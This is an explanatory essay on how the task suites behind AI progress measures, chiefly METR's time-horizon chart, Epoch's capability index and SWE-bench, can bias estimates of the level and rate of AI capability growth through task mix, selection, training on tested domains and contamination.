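# Do the tasks used to measure AI capability bias estimates of its rate of progress?

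## How capability trends are measured, and on which tasks

A capability trend is an estimate of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) systems are improving. To make one, researchers give a series of AI models the same set of tasks (a task suite), reduce each model's results to one number, and plot the numbers against the models' release dates. The slope of the line is the estimated rate of progress. The best-known trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about thirty people in Berkeley, California. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR gets most of its money from private philanthropies and accepts free computing credits, but no cash, from the large AI companies. Investors and AI researchers study its chart closely for signs that progress is speeding up or slowing down.

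The line on that chart is steep, and nearly all the tasks behind it are programming tasks or close relatives of them. If models keep doubling the length of the programming jobs they can finish, that may imply a good deal about law, nursing or management, provided that whatever gets a model through a long programming job also gets it through a long job in those fields. It may imply very little if AI companies have trained hardest for the work that is easiest to test. Many readers overlook this uncertainty. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who repost the chart often imply or state that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR was more careful from the start. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that accompanied the first version of the chart, acknowledged that the AI systems of the day could not reliably handle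 even remote executive assistance, and that nobody knew how the rapid gains would translate into real-world effects.

### From test scores to a time horizon

METR measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a stated chance of completing, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and the procedure has changed little since.

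METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and times them. The task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the successful times (an average on a logarithmic scale, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt). The AI model then attempts the same tasks as an agent, using software called a scaffold that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps. Kwa and colleagues gave each model about eight runs per task. A program scores every run. On tasks with graded scores, a run passes if it meets a threshold set at human performance.

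METR then fits a curve to each model's passes and fails:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The model's 50% horizon is h. When a task is as long as the horizon, t/h equals 1 and the chance of success is one half. A larger exponent b makes the curve steeper, so the model goes more abruptly from nearly always passing to nearly always failing as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve as σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−x). With natural logarithms, β and b are the same number. With logarithms to base 2, b equals β divided by ln 2, or about 1.44β.

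Suppose a suite has three tasks, which take a skilled human 10, 70 and 490 minutes, and a model attempts each one eight times. It succeeds seven times on the 10-minute task, four times on the 70-minute task and once on the 490-minute task. A curve with h = 70 and b = 1 fits all three success rates exactly, since 1/(1 + 10/70) is 7/8, 1/(1 + 70/70) is 1/2, and 1/(1 + 490/70) is 1/8. The model's time horizon is therefore 70 minutes. Real scores never fit a curve this exactly. If a better model comes out fourteen months later and has a horizon of 280 minutes by the same procedure, the horizon has doubled twice in fourteen months, so the doubling time is seven months. With more than two models, METR takes those that were the best available when released, fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates, and calculates the doubling time from the slope.

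The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate. Setting P to 0.8 gives a task length of h divided by 4^(1/b), which is 17.5 minutes in the example. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b of roughly 0.8 to 1. These curves are shallow enough that, at b = 1, a model with a one-hour horizon still fails one run in five on 15-minute tasks and passes one in five on four-hour tasks.

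METR cautions on its web page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI system can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks much faster than the humans did. A system with a 50% horizon of a given length may also succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

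Human working time captures only part of what makes a task hard for a model. METR's method borrows from item response theory, the branch of psychometrics behind many school and university tests, which estimates how hard a question is from who gets it right. METR uses human working time in place of that estimated difficulty. This gives the chart a unit that anyone can understand, and it works fairly well on METR's tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's public data, finds that the logarithm of human time tracks difficulty for AI well overall, with a noticeable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. But two tasks that take humans the same time can differ widely in difficulty for models, and a suite that happens to contain the easier ones will raise every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the slope of their line deserves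 more confidence than the horizon of any single model. This is right as long as an unlucky draw of tasks changes all the models' horizons by about the same factor. If it raises the newer models' horizons by a larger factor than the older ones', the slope will also be too steep.

### What is in the suite

The first version of the suite had 170 tasks from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks in 2025 | Human time per task | Kind of work |
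|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | varied software tasks, including machine learning and cybersecurity |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | machine-learning research engineering |
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | single steps from a software developer's work |

One of the shortest tasks, which takes a person about three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from a list of four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. In a task of about an hour, the model has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster by writing custom code for graphics processors. A few tasks don't involve programming, such as looking up simple facts on Wikipedia, but these are short.

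METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15, and revised the wording or human times of 53 others. The mix of subjects stayed much the same. On its page of current estimates, METR says that the tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a two-hour horizon does not mean AI can do all the intellectual work a person can do in two hours. It expects horizons to vary greatly between domains (kinds of work), and its own estimates for other domains support this.

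Each task is also well specified and self-contained, with everything needed to do it in the instructions or the computer environment, and a program can decide whether the result is right. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), points out that reinforcement learning also does best on automatically scored work. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and learns from the attempts that earn a reward, and a program that can score the task can also assign the reward. The automatic scoring that makes these tasks convenient for METR therefore also makes similar tasks convenient training material for the companies whose progress METR is measuring.

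The human times come from METR contractors who worked in the same fields as the tasks (software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity). They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top hundred universities. For the 2025 paper they made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, so the length of a typical longer task is based on the successful attempts. Researchers estimated the times for 21 HCAST tasks that had no human attempts to draw on.

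These people had no prior context for the tasks. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer rather than an experienced colleague. On a small set of real changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. An eight-hour horizon therefore refers to work that would take a capable person without prior context eight hours. If that ratio stays about the same at every task length, it affects the level of the trend (how capable models are at one date) but not the doubling time.

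### The headline doubling times

Kwa and colleagues reported in March 2025 that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days), which is the source of the chart's well-known "seven months" figure. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, the model at the top of the 2025 chart. Because o3 lay above the long-run trend line, they suggested that progress might have been faster in 2024 and early 2025.

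By January 2026 METR had more models and the larger suite, and published doubling times on both versions of it.

| Models in the fit | Original suite (170 tasks) | Revised suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days |
| since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |
| since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

Down each column, the doubling time shrinks as the fit concentrates on recent models, which is the evidence for acceleration. Comparing across each row shows the effect of changing the tasks. The top row is no real test of this, because METR did not rerun the models from before 2023 on the revised suite and carried over their old horizons. For models since 2023, changing about a third of the tasks shortened the doubling time by a fifth, even though the two fits cover mostly the same models. Horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by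 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which made the trend steeper. METR also changed its testing software at the same time, but it ran the old and new software side by side and found that this explained only a small part of the change. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it describes the trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition". The effect on the slope is modest, since the new doubling time still lies inside the old confidence interval, but it came from replacing software tasks with other software tasks.

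The doubling time reported in November 2026 is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is shorter than January's figure for models since 2023 but longer than its figure for models since 2024, so the published doubling times have not shortened steadily. They are also based on different tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which call for judgment that a program cannot score.

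Differences of this size matter because they compound. Going from a horizon of 12 hours to one of 167 hours, METR's figure for a month of work, takes a little under four doublings. That would take about two years at 196 days per doubling, or about eleven months at 89 days.

### The shortage of long tasks

METR estimates a time horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. In January, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it was using at the time.

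The estimate becomes unreliable when a test is saturated, meaning that the best models do so well on it that it no longer tells them apart. If the invented model above had passed all 24 of its runs, no failures would have bent the curve downwards, and a horizon of 50 hours would fit the scores about as well as one of 500. Only failures on long tasks can set an upper limit on the estimate, and METR had few long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks driving the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less. The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the others. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR counts 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some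 of the time. With so few tasks left to fail, a single task can change the estimate a lot. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, about 14 and a half hours as he remembered it, to something like 8 or 20.

More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays its contractors at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and it would require someone who is free for a month. In the meantime, some analysts leave the strongest models out of the trend line. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economics paper that extrapolates METR's trend, follows METR's rule of omitting models with horizons above 16 hours. It cautions that its uncertainty bands reflect the choice of models but not the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks.

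### An index built from many benchmarks

Another way to measure a trend is to pool results from many existing tests. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single number per model. The method relies on some models having taken both an easy benchmark and a hard one. Their scores show how much the two differ in difficulty, so a model that has taken only one of them can still be placed on the same scale. An old model and a new one can then be compared even if no single test suits both.

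The ECI has no natural unit like hours of work, so its trend is in points per year, with no doubling time to compare with METR's. A Russian press report on OpenAI's research agents, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives Epoch's estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024. It also gives a figure of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on a version of the index that OpenAI runs internally.

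The ECI draws on many benchmarks, so it depends less than METR's chart on the make-up of any one suite, and correlations between benchmarks make it reasonable to summarise them in one number. But it can only pool existing tests, and people build the ones that are easy to score. The same limit affects Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which looks at several measures of AI progress and finds acceleration in three. It notes that all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, and warns that work whose correctness is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

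## Say what the trend is meant to describe, and how a skewed suite would distort it

A suite made up mostly of code gives a biased picture only when people use its results to describe a wider range of work, the target population, in which code has a smaller share. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* defines a model's horizon relative to a distribution of tasks, D. The model's average success at each task length depends on which tasks D contains, so if D changes, the same model gets a different horizon, even when every measurement is correct.

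METR has described D only loosely. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, it acknowledged that it had no rigid criteria for selecting tasks and had slightly changed "the quantity being estimated". METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, warns that different reasonable extrapolations could therefore give quite different trends for horizons of months or years.

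The confidence intervals on METR's chart leave most of this uncertainty out. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts from the existing suite. The intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, and METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results. But resampling software tasks only shows how much the estimate depends on which software tasks METR happened to include, not how it would change if the suite covered other kinds of work, such as nursing.

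### Three things the trend could describe

The suite comes closest to describing the automation of AI research. Kwa and colleagues chose tasks to capture skills needed for research or software engineering, and Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* describes them as indicative of how AI agents could assist AI research. People care about this target because it could create a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that some versions of automated AI research lead to runaway growth in capabilities.

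AI research involves a lot of programming, so a code-heavy suite suits this target fairly well, though imperfectly. In January 2026 the suite had no tasks in which a model had to go back and forth with a person, although most projects that take people months require collaboration. Epoch AI also points out that the most consequential AI research happens inside the leading companies, where outsiders can't see much of it. Outsiders therefore can't easily check what mix of tasks a suite for this target should have.

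Paid work as a whole is a very different target. Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* cites an estimate that remote work accounts for roughly 35% of tasks in the US economy, and software for a smaller share. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the country, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), and the benchmarks METR examined mostly do not test the key skills of either.

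Anyone who wants a trend for paid work also has to decide how to count it. Counting hours gives low-paid work more weight than counting wages does, while counting distinct tasks weights each task equally. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, drew more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks, and included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt. Their sample covers far more kinds of work than software alone, but it still leaves out manual work.

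Some readers take the trend to describe general ability, which is harder to define because it has no agreed list of tasks. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that it has no agreed scale either. He compares it to footballing ability. We can time how fast a player runs, but footballing ability doesn't rise in proportion to running speed, and no natural unit measures the gap between a great player and a typical professional.

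A single domain could still serve as a proxy for general ability if all domains improved together. Chess, which some researchers once saw as highly relevant to building general AI, is a reason not to assume that they do. Epoch AI, crediting Tamay Besiroglu, reports that a METR-style analysis of chess would have given the programs of the early 1990s time horizons of hours or days. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, but those programs couldn't do a day's work at anything else.

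### Distortions of level and slope

A simple model shows what a skewed mix does to a trend. Suppose the horizon in each domain d doubles at a steady rate:

log2(horizon in d) = a_d + t/T_d

Here t is time in months, a_d is the domain's level at the start, and T_d is its doubling time. The suite gives each domain a weight w_d, and the target population gives it a weight v_d. Each set of weights adds up to 1. If the overall trend is the weighted average of the domain trends, the suite's line differs from the target's in two ways:

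level error at the start = Σ (w_d − v_d) a_d

slope error = Σ (w_d − v_d) / T_d

The slope error, measured in doublings per month, is zero if the suite's weights match the target's. It is also zero if every domain has the same doubling time, however skewed the weights are. A suite that is nearly all code can give the right rate of progress for work that is mostly not code, as long as the over-represented domains improve, on average, as fast as the under-represented ones.

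If a domain's horizon is 50 times shorter than software's and both double every four months, the domain will reach software's present level after log2(50), or about 5.6, doublings, which take about 23 months. The gap and doubling time resemble METR's estimates for operating a computer through its screen. A suite containing only software tasks would overstate the domain's horizon by a factor of 50 but give the correct growth rate.

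This is the reassuring case, and both METR and Epoch AI put more weight on the doubling time than on the current horizon. But a forecast of when models will reach some horizon depends on the trend's level as well as its slope. The same 50-fold gap would also take longer to close if progress were slower, about 40 months at METR's original seven-month doubling time.

Now suppose one domain doubles every 4 months and the other every 20 months, which is about METR's figure for Tesla's self-driving software. The fast domain makes up 90% of the suite but only 10% of the target.

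| | Doublings per month | Doubling time | Growth in horizon over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite | 0.9/4 + 0.1/20 = 0.23 | 4.3 months | 46-fold |
| Target | 0.1/4 + 0.9/20 = 0.07 | 14.3 months | 3.2-fold |

The slope error is 0.16 doublings a month, and the suite makes progress look more than three times as fast as it is. The calculation has to average the rates. Averaging the doubling times would wrongly give 5.6 months for the suite and 18.4 for the target. If the target is AI research instead, and 90% of AI research is also work of the fast kind, the same suite has no slope error.

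Both versions produce equally straight lines, so a good fit is not evidence that the slope is right for the target. METR's own scores can't be used to tell which version is closer to the truth either, because its suite has too few tasks from other domains to estimate how fast models improve in them.

### Distortion from a changing mix

If the suite's weights change over time, the trend can be wrong even when every domain improves at the same rate. Suppose again that two domains both double every 4 months and one is 50 times higher than the other, but the higher domain's share of the suite rises from 50% to 90% over 24 months. Real progress adds 6 doublings. A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings, so the change in the mix adds another 0.4 × 5.6, or about 2.3. The chart shows about 8.3 doublings in 24 months, a doubling time of 2.9 months instead of 4.

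When the mix stops changing, the measured doubling time returns to 4 months, and progress appears to slow. If the share had moved the other way, from 90% to 50%, the measured doubling time would have been 6.4 months. This distortion, called composition drift, is a particular problem for claims about acceleration, because a shift in the mix over the past year or two changes only the recent end of the trend line.

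Composition drift is most obvious when the tasks themselves change. This happens along METR's trend line since 2019, where the oldest models keep their horizons from the original suite. METR's revision of the suite shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 by a fifth, which suggests how large the effect could be, though that figure comes from comparing two task mixes rather than from drift along one line.

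The mix of tasks that determines a model's horizon can also change when the suite stays the same. The horizon depends heavily on tasks near the length at which the model starts to fail, and that length grows as models improve. Longer tasks are also different in kind, ranging from single steps of a developer's work at the short end to projects that include machine-learning research at the long end. The suite may have few tasks in the range that matters at a given time. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that frontier progress in 2025 took place between horizons of one and four hours, where the suite had only 14 tasks.

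Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon depended heavily on one kind of task. When METR checked its results by leaving out the 34 public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to a little over 7. Almost all of the difference came from the eight-hour research tasks in RE-Bench. On one of them, the previous model, Opus 4.5, had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the model may just be very good at this type of problem. If so, a suite with other kinds of eight-hour tasks would have put its horizon about three-quarters of a doubling lower.

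A change in slope can have other causes, so it does not prove drift. The kink in difficulty described earlier makes going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passing through the easy stretch would seem to speed up. METR's Tom Cunningham has also raised the possibility that METR's length estimates for its longest tasks are systematically wrong. That could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025 even if the kind of work stayed the same.

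Agreement between METR's chart and the Epoch Capabilities Index is also weaker evidence than it seems. Lewis argues that people design benchmarks to separate current models from those expected soon, so models and tests develop together. The acceleration that both measures show in 2024 may be an artefact of that process.

### What a pooled fit does differently

The weighted average is a simplification, because METR fits a single curve to all of a model's results instead of averaging separate horizons for each domain. METR also weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as 4 unrelated ones.

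While the domains are at about the same level, pooling and averaging give almost the same slope. As they move apart, the pooled horizon behaves more like a median and follows whichever domain has the majority of the weight. Suppose the fast and slow domains start from the same horizon, with success curves of the same shape (b = 1) and the same mix of domains at every task length. After 28 months, the fast domain is 50 times ahead. By then, models pass nearly all of the target's fast-domain tasks that are about as long as its pooled horizon, so further gains in that domain hardly move the horizon. The target's pooled horizon now doubles every 19 months, while the suite's doubles every 4.0 months. The simple formula gave 14.3 and 4.3 months, so it understates the distortion in this case.

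Pooling can even make progress appear to accelerate when neither domain has accelerated and the tasks haven't changed. If 60% of the suite comes from the fast domain and 40% from the slow one, the pooled doubling time starts at 5.9 months and gradually falls towards 4.

Because the horizon comes from a fitted curve, better scores can lower it. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on these easy tasks had made the curve shallower, so removing them made it steeper. A domain that contributes mainly short tasks can therefore move the horizon in the opposite direction from the model's scores in that domain, which couldn't happen if the horizon were a weighted average of scores.

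### Jobs that need every skill

For some questions, no set of weights gives the right answer. Suppose an AI system can take over a job only when it has an eight-hour horizon in two domains. It has a one-hour horizon in both now, and they double every 4 and every 20 months. Three doublings take 12 months in the first domain and 60 in the second, so the job has to wait 60 months. An equally weighted average of the two trends reaches eight hours after only 20. In general, domain d reaches a required horizon H_d at

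t_d = T_d × (log2 H_d − a_d)

and the date for the whole job is the latest of these. Even then the system succeeds only half the time in each domain. If its failures in the two are independent, it gets through the whole job one time in four.

METR makes this bottleneck argument about both AI research and the wider economy. It says the date and speed of automation will probably depend on progress in the last skills that AI acquires. If AI lagged at one small but necessary part of AI researchers' work, a suite that matched how they spend their time could still give much too early a date for automating that work.

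Epoch AI gives the example of email, where most messages take well under an hour to write and language models write them fluently. But answering a message about a possible job requires knowing whether the recipient wants it and when they are free, and following up on a project requires knowing what people said about it in an earlier conversation. People stay involved because they have this context, which a test of writing ability does not cover.

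The argument is strongest for full automation, because the date at which nobody is needed depends on the necessary skill that AI is slowest to acquire, rather than on the average. Companies can often reorganise work so that a person does the part AI can't yet do and AI does the rest, and much of the economic value may come that way, long before AI acquires the last skill. An average over domains is a reasonable guide to how much of the work AI could take on under such an arrangement.

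Each of these distortions leaves different traces in the data:

| Distortion | Symptom | Check that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Level: the target includes domains where models are further behind | Domain trends run parallel at different heights | Estimate horizons separately in each domain for models of the same date |
| Slope: the suite over-represents domains that improve faster | Domain trends spread apart over time | Estimate a doubling time for each domain, then average the rates using the target's weights |
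| Composition drift: the mix changes along the trend line | The overall trend bends, but the trends within domains don't | Refit the trend with the same mix of domains at every date and task length |
| Bottleneck: the job needs a skill that lags behind the average | Models score well on separate tasks but can't complete the whole job | Measure the slowest necessary skill, or test whole jobs |

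## Find out how the tasks were chosen

Developers determine a suite's weights through the choices they make while building it. They include work that a program can score, that they can afford to test, and that they know well enough to write tasks about. Few of them draw tasks at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for construct validity, meaning whether a benchmark's scores are good evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. Of these benchmarks, 17.1% used any random sampling, which requires developers to define a space of possible tasks and draw from it by chance. In 12.3%, every item came from datasets that happened to be available, and in another 27.0% some items did.

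Tasks first written for another purpose often keep features that suited that purpose. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a model's score is a poor guide to how well it handles larger numbers, which are hard for language models.

These percentages describe academic practice, since the review leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review. When two of the review's expert coders read the same article, they agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

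### Work that is convenient to test

Of the 445 benchmarks, 81.3% used exact matching, in which a program compares the model's answer with a stored one, and 40.7% used it alone. Only 13.0% used human ratings, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Automatic scoring leaves out work that takes judgment to assess, and companies find it harder to train models on such work. Leaving it out therefore probably raises both the measured level of capability and the measured rate of progress.

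Cost also affects which tasks developers choose. Thomas Kwa of METR wrote in January 2026 that they have to trade realism and diversity against the cost of building and running a benchmark. He says METR did the least work that would give a robust result because building tasks and timing people on them was so expensive. Tasks that require a model to wait for a client's reply or use laboratory equipment cost money on every run, so a cheap suite will have few of them. That probably raises the estimated level of capability too. The effect on the estimated rate of progress is less certain, because it depends on whether models improve more slowly at expensive kinds of work. They have at driving, but that doesn't show whether they do at other expensive work.

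Developers can also save money by running fewer tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) finds that a subset of medium-difficulty tasks mostly preserves the ranking of AI agents. On benchmarks with enough such tasks, the rank correlation with the full set stayed above 0.87 (1 would mean an identical order). Choosing the subset that best reproduced past rankings worked less reliably when the agents changed, and on one benchmark the correlation fell to 0.48. But a subset can preserve the ranking and still distort the rate of progress. A small improvement in a model raises scores most on tasks that current models pass about half the time, so scores on these tasks will rise faster than on the full set and reach the maximum sooner.

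Benchmark developers' own expertise also affects which tasks they choose. They tend to know programming and mathematics, fields where AI companies have also worked hard, so this filter probably raises both the measured level of AI capability and its measured rate of progress. Recruiting a wider range of contributors only partly removes this bias. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, has nearly 1,000 contributors from over 500 institutions in 50 countries. Most of them are professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The exam covers over a hundred subjects, with an emphasis on mathematics, but these are academic subjects rather than jobs.

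### Selection on expected progress

Like most benchmark developers, METR mainly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one to two years. This is sensible in practice, because a benchmark on which every model scores zero for five years can't tell the models apart. METR tries to design tasks that are equally fair to humans and models, but Kwa acknowledges "the possibility of selection bias". Developers who build tests where they expect progress will find more progress than there is on average, even if every score is correct.

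Suppose the target population is ten equally weighted domains. The time horizon doubles every 4 months in five of them and every 20 months in the other five. A developer builds benchmarks only in domains where she expects at least two doublings within a year. She therefore builds them only in the fast domains, where the horizon doubles 12/4 = 3 times a year, compared with 12/20 = 0.6 times in the slow ones.

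measured rate = 1/4 = 0.25 doublings a month, or one every 4 months

true average rate = (5 × 1/4 + 5 × 1/20) / 10 = 0.15 doublings a month, or one every 6.7 months

Over two years, the benchmarks show 64-fold growth, while the average across all ten domains is about 12-fold. Readers would not be able to see this gap in the chart, because nobody collected data on the five slow domains.

The size of the bias depends on how well the developer predicts progress and how much progress she requires. If she misjudges one domain in each group, she tests four fast domains and one slow one, and measures a doubling time of 4.8 months. If she requires only half a doubling a year, all ten domains qualify and the bias disappears. Kwa doesn't estimate either the accuracy of the predictions or the progress required for METR's suite.

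METR chose to test software for a different reason, its relevance to AI research. But the same filter can apply within software, where tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If METR passed over the kinds of tasks that models seemed unlikely to learn soon, its trend is too steep even for software work. Kwa still stands by the long-run slope, but only for software and research tasks.

### Tested domains become trained domains

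Automatically scored tasks are convenient for both training and testing, so companies tend to train models for the kinds of work that are easy to test. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how this can happen. A company has a model invent more tasks like those in a benchmark and solve them. A program checks the solutions, the company trains the model on the reasoning behind them, and the process repeats. This can produce so many millions of tasks that even an unseen test task will closely resemble something from training.

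The foundation believes this happened to two of its own benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They consist of puzzles in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it supplied the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC or its colors. In its reasoning, the model still matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC does. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concludes that models are now overfitting to these puzzles, "accidentally or intentionally". The model's use of ARC's color code is good evidence that it had seen ARC material in training, though it doesn't show how much that raised its score.

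The foundation does its official scoring on private tasks, which models can't have memorized from the web. That gives little protection if the private tasks are too similar to the public ones, because a company can train on thousands of imitations without seeing the private ones.

A model trained this way on a million programming tasks may well become a better programmer, but domains without such training may not improve as quickly. Suppose horizons double every 8 months in an untrained domain and every 4 months in a trained one. If developers test only the trained domains, they will measure a doubling time of 4 months. If companies began the training partway through the period on the chart, the trend will also bend upwards, which will look like a general acceleration.

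Even without benchmarks, companies would train models to program, because programming is profitable and its results are easy to check. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that, among other domains, they will invest first in those where they can assemble the data and expect a return. Whether or not benchmarks drive the training, models are unusually well trained in the tested domains. The bias could shrink if companies learn to train models on a wider range of work, but a benchmark developer can do little about it alone. Kwa points out that METR's automatically scored tasks will overestimate real-world performance at least somewhat unless METR builds more realistic training environments than the AI companies do.

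### The rise and withdrawal of SWE-bench

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether models can fix real software faults. Its tasks come from issues (reports of bugs or missing features) that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It passes if hidden tests for the fix succeed and the rest of the software still works. The reports, fixes and tests already existed, and a program can do all the scoring.

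Some of the original tests rejected correct solutions, so OpenAI paid experienced programmers to review 1,699 problems, with three reviewing each. In August 2024 it released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* connects the work to the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. Developers were soon routinely quoting the score when they announced new models.

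By early 2026 the best score was rising more slowly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. Most of the faulty problems had tests that were too strict. One test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor from the data company Scale AI.

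OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. It retracts the recommendation to use SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, which had stood for less than five months.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (public set) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Languages | Python | Python, Go, TypeScript, JavaScript |
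| Recent rise in the best score | 74.9% to 80.9% in six months | 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months |
| Faulty tasks in OpenAI's audit | 59.4% of 138 often-failed tasks | 27.4% of all tasks (AI agents with a human check) or 34.1% (human reviewers) |
| OpenAI withdrew its support | February 2026 | July 2026 |

Faulty tests and leaked answers affect a trend differently. A test that rejects correct solutions lowers every model's score and flattens the trend near the top. The audit of SWE-bench Verified found such tests in about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If the other problems are sound, a model that solves all of them will score about 84%, so models scoring 81% could gain only about three more points.

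Contamination, where a model has seen test problems or their solutions in training, raises scores. It can also make the trend steeper if newer models have seen more of the problems or solutions. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem word for word, for at least some tasks. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning included a setting that the hidden tests required but the problem description did not, and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

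The six-point rise in the best score amounts to only 30 problems. Contamination on the scale OpenAI found could account for a rise of that size, though this doesn't prove that models gained those points from memory. OpenAI makes the stronger claim that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real-world programming. Its examples establish that contamination exists, but they don't measure how many points it added. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in retiring it, since a contaminated benchmark can make its rivals look better. But outsiders have reached similar conclusions, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

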